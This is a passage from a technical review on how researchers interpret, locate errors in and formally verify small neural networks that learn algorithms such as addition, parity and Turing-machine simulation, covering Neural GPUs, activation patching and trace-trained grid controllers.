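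Studies of newer networks that apply one block repeatedly to a hidden state have met the same difficulty. Looped transformers pass their data through the same layers several times. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), two such models learned to follow eight links through a graph, one with eight passes and the other with six. Their predictions after each pass showed that models can reach the same answer by different routes. With only six passes, the second model could not follow just one link per pass. According to *Inside the Loop* (2026), earlier studies had not settled whether looping leads to a repeated step, partly because ordinary text provides no correct intermediate states to compare with. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another network of this kind, has 27 million weights and solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly refining its state. *Are Your Reasoning Models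 Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the state can settle at several stable points, some of them wrong solutions, and that the model stays at the first one it reaches. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that reading information from this state shows what the state can represent, not how the model works. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) describe the analysis of looped language models as "still in its infancy".

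Finally, an interpretation of one network may not apply to another. The decimal adders that Price and colleagues trained with different seeds had very different limits on carrying, so an exact description of one can't be correct for all of them. They might still share most of their procedure and differ only in details.

### Small networks whose algorithms are known

None of these obstacles makes a recurrent network unreadable in principle. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) recovered most of the algorithm in a plain recurrent network that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network had a state of 256 numbers. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer the rest correctly.

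The network treats the numbers as angles. It represents an input $a$ by the sine and cosine of $2\pi k a/113$ for a few whole numbers $k$, which Rangamani calls frequencies. Its final state contains the sine and cosine of $2\pi k(a+b)/113$. In idealized form, the score for each possible answer $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

If $c$ is the correct remainder, every cosine equals 1, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the wraparound at 113 happens automatically. A single frequency would be enough in theory, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. With several frequencies, a wrong answer that nearly matches at one of them usually scores poorly at the others.

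Rangamani found six frequencies, and the same six appeared in the input layer, the state and the output layer. He fitted the predicted sine and cosine functions to the final state, with relative errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. He also removed frequencies from the output layer:

| Frequencies removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Any one | at least 99.4% |
| Two | 100% |
| Three | 87.3% |
| Four | 28.3% |
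| Five | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.9% (chance) |

This is much stronger evidence than a plot, because it shows that the network depends on the frequencies. Because the frequencies are redundant, someone who removed them one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered.

Rangamani calls the result a complete description, which slightly overstates it. Computing the sine and cosine of the sum of two angles from the sines and cosines of each requires multiplication, and he doesn't show how the network's weights and tanh function perform it. In the earlier layers, removing one frequency also weakened others.

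Research on modular addition also suggests how to compare networks trained with different seeds. Rangamani's other runs used six to eight frequencies. Some transformers trained on the task add the two angles (the "clock" method), while others average the two points on the circle (the "pizza" method). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one candidate that appears in every group. They confirmed across many seeds and several architectures that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. If Neural GPUs are similar, two adders could have very different weights and images but share a higher-level description. That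 description would still have to explain why one adder fails after 7 carries and another after 112.

The other successful example is streaming parity, where the network reads a string of bits and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all strings of up to 10 bits, and it worked on strings of up to 10,000. They recorded the network's state after each string and grouped the strings that led to the same state. Treating each group as one state gave a finite-state machine with more states than necessary. Merging the redundant states left two, even and odd, and each 1 in the input switches the machine from one to the other.

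Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the analysis throughout training. At first, each string had its own state, as if the network were memorizing the examples. Once the network fitted the examples, many of the states merged, and accuracy rose at all lengths at the same time. They explain the merging by continuity. If two nearby states should always lead to the same outputs, moving one toward the other can also correct its predictions, so gradient descent may bring them together. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on all future outputs. States merged only with enough training data and small enough starting weights. Other networks fitted the examples equally well but never generalized.

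These networks were easier to read for three reasons. Rangamani could run every possible input, and van Rossem and Saxe could run every string up to their training length, about 2,000 in all. 20-bit addition has far too many possible inputs for that. The states had 256 and 100 numbers at every input length, while a Neural GPU's state grows with the input. The researchers also knew what to look for, because earlier work had found the sine and cosine method in transformers and the two-state machine for parity is a textbook example.

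Parity is also simpler because a machine with two states can compute it for strings of any length. No finite machine can do the same for addition when one number follows the other, and van Rossem and Saxe warn that finite machines may give an incomplete picture of networks with more complex or continuous data. Addition with one number directly above the other would be a better starting point for a Neural GPU. A hand-made rule for that layout needs only a sum bit and a carry bit in each cell, so a researcher could look for those two bits in a trained network. The researcher could then change the carry in one cell and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

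## Can an error be located and repaired?

Suppose that an ordinary program adds binary numbers in blocks of 20 bits, and a programmer finds that it gives the wrong answer when it adds 1 to a number written as thirty 1s. She prints the carry at each position. It should be 1 throughout, but it is 0 going into position 21. The line of code that starts a new block also resets the carry to 0. She removes the reset, checks that the sum is now right, and reruns the earlier tests to make sure nothing else has broken.

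A Neural GPU that fails after about 20 carries has much the same symptom. The error is just as easy to reproduce, because the network has no deliberate randomness once dropout is off. Testing a few additions with carry chains of 10, 20 and 30 positions shows roughly how long a chain must be before the network fails. The other stages of debugging are much harder.

### Finding the first wrong value

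The programmer recognized the wrong carry because she knew what the variable meant. The states of a Neural GPU have no such specification. We can work out every carry from the inputs and the correct sum. In 7 + 1, for example, the second position has the bits 1 and 0 but the sum bit is 0, so a carry must have come in. But this doesn't tell us in which cell, at which step or in which of the 24 maps the network should store that carry, and the training loss depends only on the final state. The network may not even use carries, since the networks that learned modular addition used angles instead.

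A researcher could apply the output matrix to the state after every step and read off a provisional answer. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) used this method, called the logit lens, on looped transformers in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. They trained small networks to apply a series of operations to a starting value, and scored only the final answer. They knew the correct value after each operation, so they could compare it with the network's provisional answers.

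Their results suggest that a missing intermediate value isn't always an error. In one task, each operation multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If two successive inputs are 10 and 5, the result is 6 whatever the value was before, so a network that has lost the earlier value still gets the right answer. One network generalized to longer inputs on this task even though most early values were only weakly readable.

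A stored value can also look right but be useless to the network, so checking values one by one can miss the error. In another task, the networks followed links through a graph. After some extra passes through the layers, one network's stored node was still readable 97% of the time, but a score for how well the network could take the next link from it had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04.

### Changing the responsible weights

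Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't give anyone a line of code to change. A Neural GPU applies the same kernels in every cell at every step, so it uses each kernel weight about 6,700 times in a 20-bit addition and 64 million times in a 2,000-bit one. A change that strengthens the carry at position 21 also affects how the network moves bits into place, even in short additions it already gets right.

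Checking for new errors after a repair is also harder in the network. The programmer can read her code to see which other parts depend on the line she changed, but any of the network's answers could depend on any weight, so the only general check is to run the tests again. Random tests would miss new faults on rare inputs, just as they missed the original fault.

### Retraining, reseeding and averaging

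The most obvious repair is to add the failing inputs to the training data. After Price and colleagues did this with long carries, their networks usually got carry chains of length 20 right but still failed at length 30, which was longer than any training number. Longer training numbers would presumably move the limit, but computation grows with the square of the length. Compared with a 20-digit example, a 40-digit example takes about four times as much computation, and a 2,000-digit example takes 10,000 times as much.

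Training again with another seed produces a new network rather than repairing the old one. For decimal multiplication with leading zeros, the new network makes errors on different pairs of digits. Price and colleagues infer that averaging several models would remove these errors, since the models fail on different inputs, but they give no measurement.

The inference is reasonable, but it may take more than a few models. If five networks each failed independently on 38% of the padded pairs, as one of theirs did, at least three would fail on 28% of the pairs. The average could still be right if the wrong networks disagreed with one another. But on 7% of the pairs, at most one network would have the right answer.

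Averaging is unlikely to help with long carries, because all the networks have trouble with them. If five of the 1,121 decimal adders were chosen at random to decide each digit by majority vote, the chance that at least three came from the 5.5% that handle the longest carries would be about one in 650. Testing the adders on long carries and keeping the best one would be much easier.

Kaiser and Sutskever found that averaging the outputs of five models helped. They report that such ensembles "almost always generalize perfectly on binary tasks", but give no figures. Their tests used random numbers, so an ensemble could pass them even if all five members failed at 30 carries. An ensemble also takes five times as much computation and leaves the faulty rule in each member.

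### Why a repair at one length may not last

The hypothetical fading adder, which loses 3% of a carry's strength at each step, shows how training on chains of 20 could leave chains of 30 broken. It is an illustration, not a finding about any trained network. Compare it with a rule that also restores the signal to exactly 0 or 1 after each step, whichever is nearer:

| Steps | Fading signal | Restored signal |
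|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.496 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 |

The fading signal is good enough for every chain of 20. To get chains of length $k$ right, the fraction lost per step has to be below

$$1 - 2^{-1/k},$$

which is 3.4% for 20 steps, 2.3% for 30 and 0.035% for 2,000. Training on chains of 20 may push the loss of strength somewhat below 3.4%, because a more confident output lowers the training loss a little. But no example requires it to fall a hundredfold.

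The restored signal has no such limit. If the rule works for one step, it works for any number of steps, as long as nothing else disturbs the signal by more than one half, so the rounding experiment proposed earlier might extend a network's range. But if a single step pushes a true carry below one half, rounding erases it.

A network can restore signals in this way without a discrete state. For example, the function $\max(0, \min(1, 2x - 0.5))$ turns 0.97 into 1 and 0.03 into 0. It is piecewise linear, like the hard nonlinearities that helped Freivalds and Liepins most with generalization.

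Simply making the signal stronger is riskier. Multiplying it by an extra 1.04 at each step would more than cancel the 3% loss, so a true carry would never fade. But a stray signal of 0.01 where there is no carry would also grow by about 0.9% per step, and after about 450 steps it would pass one half and become a false carry.

### A partial repair in a related network

Something close to this happened in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies the network, which is recurrent and, like a Neural GPU, repeatedly applies three-by-three kernels to a grid. It differs in other ways, such as receiving the board again at every move. It was trained by reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 boards.

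Taufeeque and colleagues found that particular maps store the network's plan. A high value at a square in one of these maps means that a box there will move in a certain direction, and the kernels extend the plan from square to square. To test this interpretation, they edited the maps for box movements and could make the network choose a different action 86% of the time. When they stopped 37 randomly chosen plan maps from carrying information between moves, the share of puzzles solved fell by 41%. Doing the same to the 37 maps classified as not storing the plan lowered it by only 10.5%.

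On larger boards, the values faded as the plan got longer, and the network failed. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the state by 1.2. Before the change, the network could solve a zigzag puzzle only up to size 15, and afterward it could solve it up to size 25. On another puzzle, the limit rose from 20 by 20 to 40 by 40. On much larger boards the plan faded again. Larger factors helped in some cases but could make the network get stuck on a wrong path while values elsewhere changed chaotically. (The main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing on a 40 by 40 board.)

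This repair came from understanding the fault and was made without retraining. It was possible partly because the game provided a specification. Taufeeque and colleagues could compare the stored plan with the moves the network later made, whereas a Neural GPU doing addition produces only a final answer. The fault also occurred everywhere, so it could suitably be repaired by changing the kernels everywhere at once.

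### Replacing part of the state

Activation patching is a more general way to look for faults. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the version in which a researcher runs a network on one input, saves some of its internal values, and writes them over the corresponding values during a run on another input. The effect on the output shows whether those values matter. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the same operation an interchange intervention.

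Replacing the entire state of a Neural GPU would reveal nothing. The network reads its input only at the start, so if it were given the state from another problem of the same length, it would just finish that problem. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) tested such a swap on convolutional networks that solve mazes. After 50 iterations on one maze, the network's state was replaced with the state from another. The paper points out that a network without access to the original input will solve the second maze. Networks that received the original maze again at every iteration went back to solving it.

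This suggests repairing the design by giving the network its input again at every step, so that it can rebuild lost information. Bansal and colleagues combined this change with training that started from partly finished computations. After training on 32-bit strings, their networks correctly reported the parity after every bit for 97% of 512-bit strings, compared with 0% for the older design. This is stronger evidence than a similar score on random additions, because each output depends on every earlier bit, and a network that used only the last 20 bits would get later outputs right only by chance. It is unknown whether the same change would let a Neural GPU handle longer carries.

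To find a fault in an existing adder, the experimenter would have to replace only part of its state. For example, when adding 1 to a row of forty 1s, the adder goes wrong after about 20 positions. The experimenter could run a second addition that is the same except for an extra 1 in the second number at position 18, which starts a fresh carry there. They would copy small parts of the state from the second run into the first, at the same step, and look for the smallest part that corrects the digits just beyond position 20. This part would be a good candidate for where the network stores the carry. Comparing it in the two runs would show whether the old carry had a weaker version of the fresh carry's pattern or a different pattern.

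The search would be large, since a 40-bit addition produces about 630,000 values even without the gates. Copying them one at a time could also miss a carry that the network spreads over several maps. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in recurrent networks trained to count, swapping single neurons worked poorly compared with swapping a learned combination of them.

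In a looped transformer running on inputs of length 30, Liang and colleagues replaced the stored value with the one from the same pass of a matching run of length 20, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The share of correct next steps rose from 5.5% to 83.6%. The weights could therefore still carry out the step, and most of the error was in the stored value. To score the swap, they needed to know the correct value after each step.

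Swaps can also fail for unclear reasons. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied additions by a language model with 7 billion weights. Simple classifiers could read the carries from its internal values. Dalton then tried to reverse a carry in each of 64 additions, chosen so that only one digit of the answer should change. Direct patching never produced the predicted answer. A learned swap produced it in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of the model's post-training and 12.5% at the final stage. The model might store carries in a more complicated form than the swaps allowed for, or Dalton might have changed values in the wrong place. The results can't distinguish these explanations.

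No one seems to have published a study that uses activation patching on a trained Neural GPU or Neural Turing Machine. The Neural Turing Machine would be easier to start with. Its head should move forward one location per step when it copies a sequence, so if it outputs one vector twice, a plot of the head's position could show the step at which the head failed to move.

To attribute an error to one transition in a Neural GPU, an experimenter would have to show that the transition turns a state known to be good into a bad one. If the carry fades by 3% per step, no transition does this. The answer first goes wrong at step 23, but that step weakens the carry by the same 3% as each of the 22 steps before it.

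## Can a learned machine be made discrete and proved correct?

If a machine's state is one entry in a finite list, a carry can't fade, because the machine is either carrying or not. A table of rules determines what it does next. If training produced such a table, a person could check it rule by rule, and any error would be in a particular rule. Researchers have now done this for addition, multiplication and the simulation of Turing machines, but they trained their networks on execution traces instead of answers alone.

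### What answers alone can't determine

Gold's 1967 theorem is part of the case for traces. It concerns a learner that receives an endless sequence of inputs to an unknown computable function, each paired with the correct output. After each pair, the learner names a program, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on one that is right for every input. Gold proved that no learning algorithm succeeds for every computable function, even if it can choose the inputs.

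The proof constructs, for any learning algorithm, a function that it fails to identify. The function outputs 0 for one input after another until the learner's current program predicts 0 for the next input. This has to happen, because the function might be 0 from there on, and the learner is supposed to identify that function too. The function then outputs 1 for that next input, and the process repeats. The learner is wrong infinitely often, so it never settles on a correct program. The function is computable, since anyone can work out its values by running the learner and following these steps.

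The theorem applies to learners that must handle every computable function. As Papazov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out learning one particular arithmetic algorithm. A learner can also go through a fixed list of programs and choose the first one that fits the examples so far, if every program on the list always finishes. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that limiting computing time is enough to remove Gold's barrier.

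A Neural GPU always stops after $n$ steps, so its possible weight settings at a fixed precision can be listed and each one tested on examples. If any setting adds correctly at every length, trying them in order would eventually find a correct adder. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't explain why trained Neural GPUs lose long carries, although the list is far too long to search in practice (about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ entries at 32 bits per weight).

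Traces remove the barrier without a time limit. Papazov and Flammarion consider a learner that is given the symbol an expert machine reads at each step and the action it takes in response, but not its internal state. The learner only has to identify a finite table of rules. It can try tables in order of size and compare each with the traces, although this takes time exponential in the size of the table. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that no method can learn every such machine from traces of polynomial length if the number of traces grows only polynomially with the number of states.

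### Programs that call themselves

An earlier paper, *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015), used more detailed traces to train an LSTM to run programs from a library, each represented by a learned vector. At every step, the network receives an observation, the current program and its arguments. It predicts which program to call next, with which arguments, and whether to return. For addition, the library might contain programs for the whole sum, for a single column, for writing a carry and for moving left.

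Each call starts with a fresh LSTM state, and the caller's state is restored when the call ends. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) describes the same arrangement in ordinary programming, where a called program has its own local variables and the caller's are restored afterward.

An addition program that loops over the columns carries its state from each column to the next, so small errors can build up. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) trained the network on programs that call themselves. Their addition program adds one column and then calls itself to add the rest. The state is reset at every call, so the network has to handle only a finite number of situations. In decimal, two digits and a carry have 200 possible combinations, plus some with blanks at the end. If the network handles each of them correctly,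 induction over the columns proves that it adds numbers of any length.

The method needed only 200 traces of numbers with up to three digits. The trained network added 5,000-digit numbers, and Cai and colleagues proved it correct for addition and several sorting tasks. They describe this as the first proof of perfect generalization for neural programs.

However, the traces have to show which program is running and where each call begins and ends, which nobody could see by watching a person add on paper. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for complete traces. Its system searches for a sequence of calls that passes a set of tests, and matched the performance of versions trained on traces. Someone still has to divide the task into programs and write a test for each one.

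### A controller that works on a grid

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained networks on visible actions alone. They extended the work in 2026 with larger tests, proofs and the simulation of Turing machines. Their controller moves over an unlimited two-dimensional grid of symbols. At each step, it reads the symbol $x_t$ in its current cell, updates a state vector $h$, writes a symbol and moves by one cell or stops:

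$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}, \qquad \text{write} = \arg\max\big(B[x_t]\,h_{t-1}\big), \qquad \text{move} = \arg\max\big(C[x_t]\,h_{t-1}\big).$$

Each symbol has its own matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, and arg max selects the action with the highest score. Papazov and colleagues call this a differentiable finite-state transducer. A finite-state transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states that produces an output for each symbol it reads.

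A controller that tracks whether it has read an odd number of 1s needs two states, which it can represent as the vectors (1, 0) for even and (0, 1) for odd. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged and reading a 1 swaps the two numbers:

$$A[0] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A[1] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the same way, a controller with $d$ numbers in its state can simulate any machine with $d$ states. But training may produce quite different matrices. The formula also does nothing to push the state back toward exact 0s and 1s, so with these two matrices a state of (0.97, 0.03) would keep that mixture forever.

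The controller visits exactly one cell at a time, without blurred attention. Such a discrete choice would normally prevent gradient descent, as in the example of reading memory location 7. But during training, the trace supplies the symbol the expert read at each step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the grid or the head's position. Because the whole sequence of symbols is known in advance, training can also use a parallel scan like the one in P-NTM.

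### The expert's way of adding

For each task, the researchers wrote an expert program that leaves only the answer on the grid. The binary addition program has 11 states and takes numbers written as usual, highest digit first. It erases the last bit of the second number and moves it left along the row below to a marker under the matching bit of the first number. It adds the bit there, passes any carry to the left, moves the marker one place left and goes back for the next bit. For 11 + 11 (3 + 3), the first number changes from 11 to 100 and then to 110, which is 6.

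The learner sees every symbol the expert reads or writes and every move it makes. The learner has to work out that the expert is in different states when it carries a 0 and when it carries a 1, because the cells along the way look the same.

| Task | Traces, 2025 | Longest test passed, 2025 | Traces, 2026 | Longest test passed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3,850 digits | 25 | 5,000 digits |
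| Decimal addition | 225 | 2,450 digits | 250 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 600 digits | 100 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 180 digits | 10,000 | 1,000 digits |

The numbers in the traces had at most 3 digits for addition and 5 for multiplication. The table lists lengths at which the best controllers made no errors. The computer's memory limited these lengths in 2025, and the researchers chose the limits in 2026.

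A trace contains much more information than an answer, so 25 traces aren't directly comparable with the 200,000 examples that Kaiser and Sutskever used. In 2025, the addition traces had up to 70 steps, and each step came with a correct action. The 2026 binary adder is still tiny, with 891 weights. (The paper lists 10,368 weights for the Neural GPU, but that figure counts only one of the three kernel banks in each layer.)

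### Repeated digits and rival procedures

At a given length, the 2026 tests used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, which gives four such pairs in binary and 100 in decimal. The controller had to match the expert's writing and movement at every step. The 2025 training data included short numbers with repeated digits, but the 2026 training data did not specifically include them, apart from one-digit numbers.

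This procedure adds the second number one digit at a time, so numbers made of repeated digits can test how it handles long carries. In 1111 + 1111, adding the first bit starts a carry that runs through the whole first number. The test with two rows of 5,000 1s therefore includes a carry across 5,000 positions, and takes 50,070,010 steps in all. Repeated digits would reveal little about long carries in a network that adds column by column.

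Success depended on the training schedule. All nine binary adders in one set of runs passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but only five also passed with repeated digits. For decimal multiplication, two of nine controllers reached 1,000 digits on both tests. Longer training didn't always help. One binary adder handled repeated digits up to length 2,630 after 200,000 updates, only 1,062 after 300,000, and 5,000 after 400,000.

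Ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs also reached the limits for binary addition and multiplication when trained the same way. This suggests that the traces and the outside grid matter more than the exact form of the controller, although each combination of network and task had only one reported run.

Training on the traces doesn't guarantee that a controller learns the right procedure. Papazov and colleagues constructed a machine with 14 states that matches the expert on every addition of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Even a complete set of traces at the training lengths would fit both this machine and a correct one. In another set of runs, five of six binary adders reached 5,000 digits, even though all six were large enough to represent the faulty machine. Gradient descent evidently favored the procedure that works on longer numbers in those runs, but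 nobody has explained why.

### Learning to run other programs

The most general of these controllers learned to simulate Turing machines. Its expert has 15 states and reads the rules of another machine from a table written on the grid, next to that machine's input. For each simulated step, it looks up the right row, follows the instruction and returns to the table. Three movable bookmarks let it jump between the table and the input instead of moving cell by cell.

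The trained controller has 4,335 weights. It learned from 75 traces of five Turing machines on inputs of up to 5 symbols. Without further training, it ran these five machines and five new ones, including machines that copy or reverse a string, on 500-symbol inputs. The longest test took 15,316,822 steps. Two of the machines had tables that grew with the test length, so these were much larger than any in training.

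The controller could run the new machines because it had learned to follow a table of rules. Someone still had to write each table, so the controller didn't discover how to reverse a string.

### Extracting a finite machine

A state vector of 11 numbers at 32 bits each has up to $2^{352}$ possible values, far too many to list. Papazov and colleagues reduce them to a short list by grouping similar states. Suppose, for example, that a trained controller replaces each bit of its input with 1 if it has read an odd number of 1s so far and with 0 otherwise. To keep the example small, let its state be a single number. On the input 10111, it produces this record:

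| Step | State before | Symbol read | Symbol written | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.02 | blank | blank, then stop | |

1. Choose a distance, such as 1, and connect any two states that are at most that far apart. Here all six states end up in one group, since a chain of short gaps is enough to connect them.
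2. Look for contradictions. The single group writes 1 after reading a 1 at steps 1 and 4 but writes 0 at steps 3 and 5, so no single rule can describe it.
3. Halve the distance to 0.5 and start again. There are now three groups: E, with 0.00, 0.02 and 0.04; F, with 0.98 and 1.00; and G, with 1.60.
4. Merge groups where the rules require it. From E, reading a 1 leads to F at step 1 and to G at step 4. A deterministic machine can have only one next state, so F and G become one group, called O.
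5. Check again for contradictions. There are none, so the remaining groups are the states of the extracted machine.

| Group | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (even) | not yet seen | writes 1, goes to O | stops |
| O (odd) | writes 1, stays in O | writes 0, goes to E | not yet seen |

Further runs would fill in the missing entries. A last step merges any states that have the same outputs and equivalent next states, but the two states here behave differently, so they stay separate.

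For binary addition, 100 runs gave a machine with 22 states, twice as many as the expert has. The expert uses one state to carry a 0 to the left and add it, while the extracted machine uses three, one for the first step, one for the remaining steps and one for the addition. For decimal multiplication, the extracted machine has 182 states and the expert has 108. The extraction never uses the expert's internal states, but the researchers chose 1,645 of the 2,000 decimal multiplication inputs to cover the different situations in the expert's procedure.

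They also trained a version whose matrices consist of probabilities. Each column gives the probabilities of the possible next states or actions, and further training adds a growing penalty on uncertainty,

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The penalty is 0.46 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and zero when one of them is 1. Taking the largest entry in each column then gives a finite machine directly. The machine for binary addition has 17 states and reuses some of them in ways the expert does not. It uses one state both to scan the second number and to begin carrying a 1 to the left. This version worked for binary arithmetic and for simulating Turing machines, but it couldn't fit even very small sets of decimal traces.

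Van Rossem and Saxe also grouped the states of a trained network to extract their two-state parity machine, but a finite machine alone can't add numbers written one after the other. Papazov and colleagues can extract a finite controller because the memory that grows with the numbers is stored on the grid as plain symbols. In a Neural GPU, that memory consists of learned vectors, so someone would have to find discrete values for the cells and a rule for how they change together.

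### What the proofs cover

An algorithm can determine whether two finite machines that read strings from outside always give the same outputs. No algorithm can do this for machines that write on an unlimited grid and read their own writing. Papazov and colleagues prove that no general method can calculate how long test inputs must be to tell two such machines apart. For example, two controllers might both simulate some other program for as many steps as their input has symbols, and act differently only if that program halts. If it halts after a million steps, no test with fewer than a million symbols will reveal the difference. A method that could calculate the necessary length would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

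Proofs are still possible for particular machines. For binary addition, the proof follows the number that the expert is building up. Let $A$ be the value of the first number and $b_0, b_1, \ldots$ the bits of the second, lowest first. After the machine has processed $k$ bits, the grid holds

$$C_k = A + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} b_j\,2^j.$$

For 3 + 3, this gives 3, 4 and 6. The proof divides the procedure into 27 phases, such as finding the plus sign or passing on a carry, and matches each phase with states of the expert and of the extracted machine. It then uses 50 checks to show that, for every symbol that can appear in a phase, both machines write the same symbol, move the same way and enter matching states. By induction over the steps, the machines agree on numbers of any length, including those with leading zeros.

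One of these checks covers long carries. When the expert is passing on a carry and reads a 1, it writes 0, moves left and stays in the same state, and the extracted machine does the same. This rule applies at every position, so the carry cannot fail, however long it is.

There are eight such proofs, covering binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and the simulation of Turing machines. The one for decimal multiplication needs 1,509 checks. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. Programs check the individual rules, but people have to read and check the arguments that extend them to all lengths.

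The proofs apply to the extracted machines, and they cover the neural controllers only under further assumptions. For machines obtained by grouping, the assumption is that no additional run, on any valid input of any length, would change the extracted table. The table for binary addition stopped changing after the fourth of 100 runs, which is encouraging. But the assumption is close to what we would like to prove, since it rules out any input that would take the controller into an unfamiliar state.

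For the version with probabilities, the assumption is a number that one could in principle bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the controller's state and the intended clean state, $\rho$ the largest rounding error in a score, and $\mu$ the smallest lead of the correct action over any other, then the controller always acts correctly if

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

But $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every input and every step. In the binary adder, the largest entry in each column was within $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of 1. If each step permanently lost that fraction of the state, half of it would be gone after about 5.8 million steps, roughly enough to add two 1,700-digit rows of 1s. This is a pessimistic estimate, and longer training reduced the unwanted probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the computer can represent. Even so, sharp matrices alone don't prove that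 the neural controller works at every length, so anyone who needs a guarantee can run the extracted machine instead.

### Language models trained on similar traces

In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on text that recorded a program's steps in order, with each step kept small and its inputs copied out just before they were needed. On addition, the model got 97.0% of problems right at the training lengths, 92.5% at medium lengths and 86.5% at the longest. Two earlier formats for the training text gave 24% and 35% at the longest lengths.

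Without small steps, accuracy on long problems in a recursion task fell from 87% to 32%. But even with them, the model made errors at every length. Even if it got 99.985% of steps right, it would almost never complete a million-step trace correctly. Hua and colleagues didn't extract a finite machine from the model, and its answer to a long addition still has to be checked.

The networks that Malach and colleagues trained to use an external memory are closer in design to the grid controllers. Malach and colleagues prove that, for any tractable task, there are traces from which a simple learning algorithm can generalize to all greater lengths. However, their definition of generalization allows a small error rate, and their evidence for the networks they trained is experimental.

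### The price of a demonstration

Every trace comes from a procedure that already works. Papazov and colleagues wrote the 11-state adder by hand before training a network to imitate it, and they could have put its rules directly into the weights, as in the parity example.

Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, takes that direct route. The design has a controller and memory, like a Neural Turing Machine, but Leon specifies the weights instead of training them. To find the smallest number in a list, for example, one module repeatedly computes

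$$\min(x, y) = \frac{x + y - |x - y|}{2}$$

and stores the result. The memory access is a soft attention so sharp that the weight on other cells is about $e^{-10{,}000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Leon also built a network that sorts a list of $n$ numbers in $n(n+1)/2$ steps, and one that finds a shortest path in a graph with seven nodes. The path-finding network works only for that graph, because its weights encode the steps of that particular search.

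If someone has a complete set of rules, building the network from them is simpler than training it, and its correctness follows from the construction. Learning from traces is more useful when people can observe a procedure without knowing its rules, as when a student watches a teacher at a blackboard. The experiments imitate this situation by hiding the expert's states, but every expert was a short program the researchers had written. The proofs also relied on knowing those programs, because each proof matches the extracted machine with the expert phase by phase.

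The other drawback is speed. When the controller runs on its own, the next symbol it reads depends on the move it has just made, so it can't use the parallel scan. To add numbers written one after the other, a single head has to travel back and forth between them, and with a fixed number of states it can carry only a little information on each trip. The number of steps therefore grows roughly with the square of the length. To add two 5,000-digit rows of 1s, the learned adder takes 50 million sequential steps. A Neural GPU would take 10,001, but it would do about a thousand times as much arithmetic in total.
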